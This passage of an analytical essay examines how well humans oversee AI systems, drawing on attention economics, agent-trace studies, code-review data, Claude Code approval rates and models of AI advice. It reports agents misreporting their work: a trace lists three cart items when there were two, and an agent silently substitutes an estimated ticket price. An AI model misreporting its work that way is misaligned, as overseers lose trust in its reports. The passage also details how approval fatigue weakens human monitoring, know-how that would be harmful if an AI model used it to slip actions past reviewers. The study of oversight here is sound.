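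The wording made more difference than the bonus. When Enke and colleagues presented the same kind of problem using counts of people and a diagram, 26% of answers were approximately right, compared with 11% when they used percentages. An employer with a limited budget might do better to rewrite the warning than to increase the bonus.

Another task fits the third view of attention. Students used digits from their phone number and year of birth to produce a number that was always close to 20 or 80. They said whether an unrelated quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity. The number was obviously irrelevant, but students who had a high number gave higher estimates, and the larger bonus did not significantly reduce their errors. This is hard to explain as a sensible use of a cue that is usually informative.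 However, the students had to compare the quantity with the number before estimating it, so the number did not merely catch their eye.

### Do people know what their attention costs?

Someone who allocates her attention well should also know how much an easier task is worth to her. Suppose a summary tool would raise an overseer's accuracy from 70% to 90%. If the bonus for a correct decision goes up by a dollar, she should be willing to pay about 20 cents more for the tool, because it makes her 20 percentage points more likely to earn the extra dollar. This holds however hard she finds it to pay attention, as long as she knows how hard it is and the bonus increase is small enough that her accuracy hardly changes.

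Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the incentives for accuracy and measured how much people would pay to make attention easier. In every experiment, people would pay more when the incentives were higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged how hard attention was for them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove this bias.

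People may pay more attention when more is at stake and still misjudge how much attention a decision deserves. This is a problem for every theory in which people weigh the effort of paying attention against its benefits. It also means that an employer shouldn't conclude that a tool is useless just because overseers don't ask for it.

### Tennis umpires under review

Professional tennis is one of the few settings outside the laboratory where we can know both what a person decided and what the right decision was. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows the whole stadium where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses those earlier recordings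 to compare umpires' first calls with and without the threat of a public reversal.

With Hawk-Eye review in place, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. The rules may explain why. When Hawk-Eye shows that an "in" call during a rally was wrong, the point is over. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide in front of everyone whether to award the point or replay it.

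It is much less clear that umpires paid closer attention. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, with a standard error of 0.8, so the difference could be chance. For shots other than serves, the error rate fell by 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. These shots are slower, and Almog and colleagues suggest that extra attention can help more with them. It may not help much when an umpire judges a fast serve, just as it may not when a person judges an angle.

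Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches took place before it was introduced. However, ball positions and speeds were similar in both periods. Within matches, umpires also shifted their calls away from the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

The overseer checks a machine rather than being checked by one, but her employer could give her the same incentives as the umpires. If it investigates every harmful proposal she approves but never looks at the harmless ones she rejects, she can protect herself by rejecting more, without reading any more carefully. Counting her mistakes might not reveal the damage. In Almog and colleagues' calculations, the umpires' response made review more valuable if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but less valuable if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out"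 call.

### What remains of the three views

The idea that people gather more information when it is worth more to them holds up well for tasks in which looking harder helps, but the Shannon model does not accurately predict how much more they gather. In the earlier example, raising the payoff for catching harm from 1 to 10 turned an overseer who read nothing into one who missed only one harmful proposal in 4,000. In the ball experiment, a prize 19 times as large eliminated only about a quarter of people's mistakes. An employer would be wise to expect an effect closer to the one in the experiment.

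Perceptual distance explains why people make more mistakes on close cases, and the results for angles and hard shapes suggest that higher stakes help least with these cases. If so, a bonus helps least with the near misses that an overseer is most likely to overlook. It is still reasonable to treat attention capacity as fixed for tasks like judging angles, and perhaps over a whole working day.

The experiments with balls, dots and shapes don't seriously test the third view, because nothing on those screens distracted people from what they needed to see. A better test would give overseers reports with a prominent but irrelevant warning, offer some overseers a larger bonus than others, and record whether the larger bonus makes them read past the warning to the sentence that matters.

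## What people overseeing AI systems take in

People reviewing an AI's work have to decide what to check, often from a record that the AI wrote itself. In a laboratory experiment with coloured balls on a screen, by contrast, participants know exactly what to check, and nothing on the screen misleads them. Studies of people reviewing AI work are less tidy than the laboratory experiments but closer to the overseer's situation.

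### Finding errors in an agent's record

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by clicking through web pages. Agents usually produce a trace, a running record of their plans, actions and reasons, which the user can read to check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

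In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results in the table reflect both their work and the agent's.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

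People missed small errors that changed the result. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, one after the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

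Perceptual distance helps explain why people missed the estimate, because an invented ticket price looks like a real one. But people also chose to read very little. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. This makes sense if errors usually show in the answer, but these errors didn't. One participant saw that the agent had left the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

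The participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tried three types of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. With each type of summary, participants judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong, and could open the full trace at any time.

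| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. People using the specification also took the longest and went back to the full trace most often, so they may have caught more errors just because they read more.

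People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence, since an agent can follow one and still misread a single page. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same shortcut among experienced developers, who trust that an agent will do what its plan says and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper describes such shortcuts as practical but risky. As with the length of an explanation, it is hard to tell whether people rely on a reasonable-looking plan out of habit or because doing so has worked well for them in the past.

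### A faster interface that found no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

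The published averages are detailed enough for us to work out the counts in the table.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

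People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% entirely because of two right answers that people had rejected with the original display. With only 24 wrong answers per display, chance could easily hide a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

In the Shannon model, an overseer who finds checking easier should take in more information and make better decisions. These participants mostly saved time instead. One reason may be that the interface helped them read the agent's opinion of its work more than it helped them check the work. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick.

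The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the original display, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so an employer could have found some of the errors by rechecking low-confidence approvals. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. The estimate is based on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks caused the change. That would fit the third view, since the ticks are highly visible, but readers may also have taken them as evidence that somebody had checked.

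### Reviewing code when the volume doubles

Software companies keep detailed records of code review. A developer who wants to change a program submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

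By April 2026 the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
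| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a commented review rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approving twice as many without comment. Fixed capacity predicts this pattern. If each bit of information always took the same effort to process, reviewers would have read each new pull request as carefully as the old ones, however many there were.

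Other changes could also have produced the same pattern. An automated reviewer had usually checked the code already, leaving fewer problems for a person to find, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some pull requests. In both cases, a rational reviewer would read less even if she had attention to spare.

The company's crude measures of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers may have skimmed the changes that least needed reading, as the Shannon model predicts. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in maintainability. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes also leaves out bad changes that nobody has noticed.

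*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that reviewers didn't single out AI-written code for lighter review. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

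In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is harder to reconcile with sensible attention, because we would expect a reviewer to read more closely when she knows less about the author. Perhaps outsiders took on simpler tasks, a possibility the study recommends looking into.

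Some developers now use AI to decide where to focus when they review code, much of which AI also wrote. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of the developers it surveyed used AI to choose which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between whole pull requests.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve requests without reading them.

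The rate alone can't establish that. Each row of the table describes an overseer who approves about 97% of requests.

| Requests that are harmful | Harmful requests she rejects | Harmless requests she rejects | Information in her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | None | 0.19 bits |
| 10% | 26% | 0.25% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | None |

The first overseer never makes a mistake. The second, the Shannon overseer from the earlier example with λ = 0.4, reads a little. The third rejects requests at random. Even approving every request unread may be an overseer's best policy if harm is rare enough.

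A user's approval rate limits how much information her decisions can carry, because a decision can't carry more information than its entropy. At a 97% approval rate, the limit is 0.19 bits per request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so their decisions about plans could carry up to 0.96 bits each. This difference fits the idea that people read most when they are unsure what to do. A user can't be sure in advance that a plan is what she wants, whereas most commands are routine. But a person who rejects a plan may only want to change it, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance.

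To measure how many harmful requests people catch, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

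This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers had little at stake. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and some may have read the command and assumed it could do no damage. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

All three views can account for the decline over a session. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another, so she gains less from reading it. She may also be tired, which makes it harder to concentrate, or clicking may have become a habit. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop checking closely what they approve. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for different points in the session come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked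 faster from the start. Telling testers in advance how many commands would be dangerous would help to separate the effect of what they had learned from the effects of fatigue and habit.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience over months. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

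The higher interruption rate is weak evidence of close watching. People sometimes interrupt because the agent is slow or because they already have what they need. Someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, so the rate could rise when people stop approving every step, even if they pay no more attention. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more to begin with.

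A gradual change in the average can hide abrupt changes in individuals. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of a task to give to an AI and how hard to check the result. For any amount of checking, each additional bit of work she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so she does best to delegate everything or nothing. A slight change in her ability or the AI's can make her switch from one to the other. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, because a user either turns off manual approval for a session or leaves it on. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow individual users and see whether they switch suddenly and stay switched.

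### Easier checking and higher pay

The clearest experimental evidence that people weigh up whether to check an AI comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In its five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The studies measured overreliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

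In earlier experiments, explanations generally hadn't reduced overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had saved people too little effort. In one earlier task, for example, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, and a person who solves the maze or checks the explanation always ends up with the correct answer. Accepting the AI's answer without checking it is then worth 8 on average.

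| Situation | Accept unchecked | Solve it herself | Check the explanation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (solving takes 1, checking takes 1) | 8 | 9 | 9 | Solve or check |
| Hard maze, clear explanation (5 and 1) | 8 | 5 | 9 | Check |
| Hard maze, difficult explanation (5 and 4) | 8 | 5 | 6 | Accept |
| Hard maze, no explanation, correct answer worth 30 | 24 | 25 | – | Solve |

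In this example, an explanation reduces overreliance only if the maze is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In the experiments, too, explanations reduced overreliance only with harder mazes, and they helped more when they took less effort to understand. In a fourth study, with 114 people, higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

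These results are difficult to explain if people simply defer to whatever an AI tells them. But a maze is a favourable case, because anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it runs into a wall. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues applied much the same idea to a real agent's work, and people saved time without catching more errors. A wrong assumption in that work is harder to see than a wrong turn in a maze, because nothing on an aquarium's website shows that the assumption is wrong.

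A later experiment on stakes was also less encouraging. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses with an AI's help, and the high-stakes group took significantly longer than the low-stakes group. Median trust in the AI was identical in the two groups, so the extra time doesn't seem to reflect greater suspicion. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, with odds about three times as high for each additional unit of time. The high-stakes group showed no such association. Like the Nairobi students with the $130 bonus, they seem to have gained little from the extra time. However, people also take longer over cases they find difficult, which makes such associations hard to interpret.

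### Deciding under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people relied somewhat more on AI advice when they were under time pressure. Its 28 participants made pathology assessments with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. The main measure, how far they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Relying more on the AI could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on whether its advice was right.

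Other experiments have had mixed results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, reviews one in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Another experiment, run with and without time pressure, showed people the recommendation either before or after they made their own decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster than those who decided first, and about as accurately.

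The theory may reconcile some of these findings. Time pressure leaves an overseer with less attention to give, so she moves towards whatever she would do without further thought. That may be her own answer if she has already made up her mind, or the AI's recommendation if it comes first. The pathology result doesn't fit neatly, because its measure starts from people's own estimates and they still moved further towards the AI under time pressure. Participants who were more confident in their own judgement did rely on the advice slightly less, though that result was only borderline significant.

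*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools and tests it on 40 people who had either one hour or four hours to build a web application. The paper assumes that people rely on AI more when they are short of time, and treats a higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works. A higher score therefore can't also be independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

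When an overseer has five minutes instead of twenty, it matters most which checks she drops. The Shannon model predicts that she drops the least valuable ones first. If prominence directs her attention instead, she keeps reading the banner and the first page and never gets to page 31. A measure of overall reliance can't distinguish these two patterns.

### Predictions and findings

| Influence | Prediction | Evidence from people using AI |
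|---|---|---|
| Stakes | People who choose what to learn check more when errors cost more | Higher pay reduced overreliance in mazes; higher stakes lengthened diagnoses without clearly improving them |
| Trust in the AI | People who expect fewer errors read less | Experienced users approve more automatically, but they may differ from other users in other ways |
| Ease of checking | Easier checks lead to more information and better decisions | True for mazes; with an agent's trace, people saved time but caught no more errors |
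| Prominence | Visible features draw attention and confidence whether or not they are informative | Green ticks may have raised confidence in wrong answers, but the new interface changed many other things too |

The evidence best supports the broad idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Support for the Shannon model is much weaker, because these studies seldom vary stakes or reliability widely enough to test its exact predictions. Perceptual distance is a good explanation for the errors that people missed in traces, but nobody measured how closely those errors resembled correct steps. A test of prominence would need a simpler change than a new interface, such as showing the same tick in a bright colour to some readers and in plain grey to others.

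All of these studies also leave out what people absorbed, and record only what they decided, how long they took or how sure they felt. In the first study of traces, some people noticed an invented price and still ended up with a wrong total, so their answers didn't show what they had noticed. Confidence ratings in the third study also picked up something that decisions missed. A Shannon overseer would be equally confident every time she approved, since each of her actions goes with a single belief. But with the original display, people were less confident when they accepted wrong answers than when they accepted right ones, so they must have picked up something that didn't change their decisions. A reviewer's silent approval is even less informative, because she may have read every line or none.

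People's decisions therefore show only the minimum they took in, and eye-tracking shows where they looked but not what they understood. Researchers could test this more directly by asking the overseer, right after she approves, whether the report mentioned any other copy of the backup. They could include the sentence about another copy on page 31 for some overseers and leave it out for others, then compare the answers. The question would have to be a surprise, because an overseer who expected a quiz would read the report differently.

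## Can accurate advice make decisions worse?

Accurate AI advice can make an overseer's decisions worse. The advice gives her more information to start with, but she may then check less, and the advice doesn't always make up for the checks she drops. This can happen even if the AI has no aims of its own and she knows exactly how far to rely on its advice, takes it in without effort, and then decides how much more to find out for herself.

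### An AI that does part of the checking

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modelled a person who makes a yes-or-no decision with a machine's help. The right answer depends on two pieces of evidence. The machine reads one perfectly and reports it. The person can then learn more, and each bit of information takes a fixed amount of mental effort, as in the Shannon model.

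We can apply this to the queue in which 10% of proposals are harmful. Suppose a deletion does harm only if someone still needs the files and no other copy exists. The AI reliably reports whether there is another copy. There is one for 75% of proposals, so those are harmless, and 40% of the rest are harmful. The table uses the model's formulas to compare an overseer who has plenty of time (λ = 0.2) with one in a hurry (λ = 0.5). A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake 0.

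| | Plenty of time, no AI | Plenty of time, with AI | Hurried, no AI | Hurried, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99.3% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmful proposals approved (share of all proposals) | 0.61% | 0.10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Harmless proposals rejected (share of all proposals) | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Information she absorbs herself | 0.41 bits | 0.23 bits | 0 bits | 0.11 bits |

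Both overseers make more correct decisions with the AI, but both also reject slightly more harmless proposals. Without the AI, the hurried overseer approves everything unread, so she never rejects a harmless proposal. When the AI flags the proposals with no other copy, she becomes unsure enough about them that they are worth reading. She then catches about four-fifths of the harmful ones but also wrongly rejects some harmless ones.

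With the AI, the overseer with plenty of time cuts their reading by nearly half, while the hurried one starts to read. Boyacı and colleagues find that accurate input can increase a person's effort when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. An employer who introduces the AI to relieve overworked staff could find them spending more time on each decision, although the decisions would be better.

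Accuracy never falls in this model because of how it depends on belief. If p is the probability of harm after the AI's report, the overseer's accuracy after any further reading is

max(p, 1 − p, e^{1/λ}/(1 + e^{1/λ}))

The graph of this function is high at both ends, where she is already sure, and flat in the middle, where she reads until more confidence isn't worth the effort. The function is convex, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The AI's report moves her belief from 10% to either 0% or 40%, which average to 10% when weighted by their probabilities. Her average accuracy at the two new beliefs therefore can't be lower than her accuracy at the old one.

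In the paper's *Electronic Companion*, Boyacı and colleagues extend the result to a machine that makes mistakes at known rates and to a person who only partly trusts it. With partial trust, the machine can increase either type of error, but never both at once. They also add a third state in which the right answer is "inconclusive", and accuracy still never falls. That extension makes the important assumption that every correct answer is worth the same.

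### Explanations that show when to trust the AI

In *Beyond the Black Box*, the same three researchers model explanations as clues to how good an AI's prediction is. In a given case, the AI is either perfect or no better than a coin toss, and the explanation indicates which with some reliability. They measure overreliance and underreliance (rejecting the AI's answer when it is right).

For example, suppose that half of all proposals are harmful, the AI is perfect on 60% of them, and the overseer reads until she is 90% sure (λ ≈ 0.455). The formulas in the paper's *Electronic Companion* give these results.

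| Reliability of the explanation | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions | Information she absorbs herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 8.75% | 1.25% | 90% | 0.25 bits |
| 70% | 8.75% | 1.25% | 90% | 0.21 bits |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.21 bits |

The 70% explanation saves her some reading but does not change her accuracy, because she still reads until she is 90% sure, whether the explanation is encouraging or not. Her accuracy improves only when an explanation can make her more than 90% sure without any reading, which in this example requires a reliability of about 73%. An experiment with weak explanations could therefore show no effect on accuracy even if people used them sensibly.

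Better explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. They can also add to her work when she has little time. If λ rises to 0.66, she absorbs only 0.04 bits without an explanation, because she mostly follows the AI. A perfect explanation raises this to 0.13 bits, because it shows her which predictions are worthless and she has to judge those cases herself. Boyacı and colleagues find that explanations add work in this way when a person is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the AI, which is when she most needs an explanation.

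### The general condition

Chen and colleagues show that advice is not always this safe. They allow any finite number of states, actions and payoffs. They also allow any uniformly posterior-separable cost, the family described earlier in which effort depends on how much some measure of uncertainty falls.

Let G(μ) be the decision quality a person reaches if she starts from belief μ and then does as much checking as is worthwhile for her. If the AI's message y moves her belief to μ_y, the advice does not reduce decision quality as long as

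Σ_y P(y) G(μ_y) ≥ G(μ)

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every possible AI and every prior exactly when G is convex. If G isn't convex, there are two beliefs at which her decisions are worse, on average, than at some belief between them, where that belief is the average of the two with the same weights. If she starts at the belief in between, an AI with only two messages can move her to one or the other of the two beliefs, and her decisions get worse on average even though both messages are accurate.

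With two states, G is convex for any payoffs and any cost in the family. Every belief is a point on a line from "certainly harmless" to "certainly harmful". If she doesn't read, the value of her best action is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, so it is convex. In a range of beliefs where reading is worthwhile, reading moves her belief to one end of the range or the other, so G follows a straight line between the values at those ends. Replacing part of a convex curve with a straight line between two of its points leaves the curve convex.

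The overseer who only has to tell harmful proposals from harmless ones is therefore safe from this problem. Under the Shannon cost, she is also safe if there are four equally bad kinds of harm, because she treats them as one state. She is no longer safe if some harms are much worse than others, or if a proposal can be harmless, mildly useful or urgently needed. With three states, advice about one can change whether the other two are worth telling apart.

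### A doctor who stops testing

Chen and colleagues give an example of a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the case is severe, 1 if it is low-risk, and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment unsafe. Not treating is worth 0. The prior probabilities are 10% for severe, 30% for low-risk and 60% for unsafe. The doctor can run tests at a Shannon cost with λ = 1 per nat.

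An AI then flags every severe case and no others. The table shows the doctor's choice probabilities as the number of patients treated out of 1,000.

| Type of patient | Number | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsafe to treat | 600 | 9 | 0 |

With the AI, the doctor treats every flagged patient and no one else. She makes no mistakes with severe cases and never treats anyone for whom treatment is unsafe, but she misses all the low-risk patients who would have benefited.

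She has good reasons to stop testing. An unflagged patient is twice as likely to be unsafe to treat as to be low-risk, so she wouldn't treat without a test. Even a perfect test would gain her at most 1 for each low-risk patient, and only a third of unflagged patients are low-risk. Before the AI arrived, testing was worthwhile because it also found severe cases, which are worth three times as much. By Dean's test for choosing without reading, the sum for an unflagged patient is e/3 + 2e^{−3}/3 ≈ 0.939. This is below 1, so she does best by not testing these patients at all.

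| | Decision quality | Cost of testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| With the AI | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Decision quality falls by 17.6%, while the doctor's net value more than doubles. Treating severe cases better adds 0.043 to decision quality, and no longer treating unsafe cases adds 0.026, but missing low-risk patients subtracts 0.133.

Under the Shannon cost, accurate advice never reduces net value, so the doctor could honestly say the AI helped, and a survey of users would not reveal the worse decisions. This does not hold for every cost. Chen and colleagues give another example, with a different measure of uncertainty, in which accurate advice lowers both decision quality and net value.

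The harm also depends on how carefully the doctor would have worked without the AI. The results below come from changing only the price of attention in the example.

| Price of attention (λ, per nat) | Decision quality without the AI | Decision quality with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 0.434 | 0.362 |
| 1.0 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| 1.3 | 0.261 | 0.300 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.300 |

At prices of 0.5 and 0.8, the doctor still tests some unflagged patients, but too few to match her results without the AI. At prices of 1.3 or more, she would test so little without the AI that using it improves her decisions. A trial in an overworked clinic could therefore show that the AI helps, even though the same AI makes decisions worse in a clinic with more time.

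### Where the saved effort goes

Patients gain nothing when the AI shortens the doctor's day, so it makes sense for them to judge it only by the quality of the doctor's decisions. But the doctor's effort matters too, and a hospital that takes its doctors' time into account might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions if the AI saves a lot of it.

The effect on decisions also depends on whether the doctor uses the saved effort on other patients. So far, each unit of attention has reduced her payoff, and she has not used the attention she saved elsewhere. Suppose instead that she has a fixed capacity, averaged over many patients, equal to the 0.244 nats per patient she used before. She would then use all of it on unflagged patients, and decision quality would rise to about 0.478.

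Under the Shannon cost, accurate advice can never lower decision quality for someone with this kind of fixed capacity. She could still run the same tests as before, and they would use no more capacity, because with the advice she already knows some of what they reveal. If she chooses different tests, they must lead to better decisions.

In the earlier code-review data, attention looked more like a fixed capacity. If good advice saves time for an overseer with a full queue and a fixed working day, she may likewise spend it on the next proposal. Accurate advice is more likely to do harm when she can finish early or spend the time on something her employer values less.

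### A routine category that draws attention

The doctor's problem arose because she stopped testing. Accurate advice can also make decisions worse when a person keeps checking, by changing which distinctions she tries to make.

In Chen and colleagues' second example, a person sorts cases into four categories. Three are serious, each with a probability of about 12.7% and a reward of 30 for a correct answer. The fourth is routine, with a probability of 62% and a reward of only 5. Attention takes a lot of effort (λ = 100), so she does only a little better than guessing.

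Without advice, she never chooses the routine category, because a random serious category is worth 3.8 on average even if she reads nothing, while the routine category is worth 3.1. An AI then sends one of two messages.

| | No advice | "Probably routine" (80% of cases) | "Probably serious" (20% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of routine | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| Probability of each serious category | 12.7% | 10% | 23.3% |
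| How often she chooses routine | Never | 85% | Never |
| Decision quality | 4.594 | 3.593 | 8.462 |

Decision quality averages 4.567 with the AI, down from 4.594 without it. After the "probably routine" message, choosing routine without reading is worth 3.5, while choosing a serious category at random is worth 3. She therefore makes routine her usual answer and puts much less effort into telling the serious categories apart. Had she kept ignoring the routine category and reading as before, her decision quality after this message would have been 3.627, and the average would have stayed at 4.594. The change lowers her decision quality after this message by about 0.033 and saves her about 0.230 in effort.

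Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution. For tasks in which a person has to name the right category, they derive a test for whether it can happen. Let w_i be the value of a correct answer in category i, and let E_i = e^{w_i/λ}. When a new category k joins the set J that she already considers, advice can do harm if

w_k E_k/(E_k − 1) < [Σ_{i∈J} w_i E_i/(E_i − 1)²] / [1 + Σ_{i∈J} 1/(E_i − 1)]

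and there are beliefs at which she is just about to add k to that set. The left side is what the new category contributes to decision quality, and the right side is what she loses by paying less attention to the others. Here the left side is about 102.5 and the right side about 103.7. With only two serious categories, the right side would be about 98.5 and the advice would be safe.

The test is never met with three categories, or with any number of categories if every correct answer is worth the same. This explains why the three-state extension by Boyacı and colleagues was still safe. The treatment example fails with three states because it is a different task, in which the doctor has only two actions and one of them is right for two types of patient.

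The loss in the triage example is 0.6%, much smaller than the doctor's 17.6%. Chen and colleagues show that both losses remain when the numbers change slightly. Their theorems establish when accurate advice can do harm but don't estimate how often it does so in the workplace.

### Better advice and easier reading

One source of advice is more informative than another, in the Blackwell order, if adding noise to the first could produce the second. When getting information takes no effort, more informative advice is at least as good for every decision. But if people respond to it by checking less, their decisions can get worse.

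In the treatment example, suppose the AI examines a random share of patients and the doctor knows which ones. As this share rises from zero to 100%, the advice becomes more informative, but decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the developers then improve the AI so that it gives a full diagnosis for some patients and the old severe-or-not flag for the rest, decision quality rises with the share of patients who get a full diagnosis. It returns to 0.364 when that share is about 21% and reaches 0.600, the maximum possible, when every patient gets one.

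Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some advice does harm. A company that judges each version of its AI by predictive accuracy alone could therefore release a series of more accurate models that make decisions worse for a while. The problem disappears if the AI can always identify the state, but few advisers can do that.

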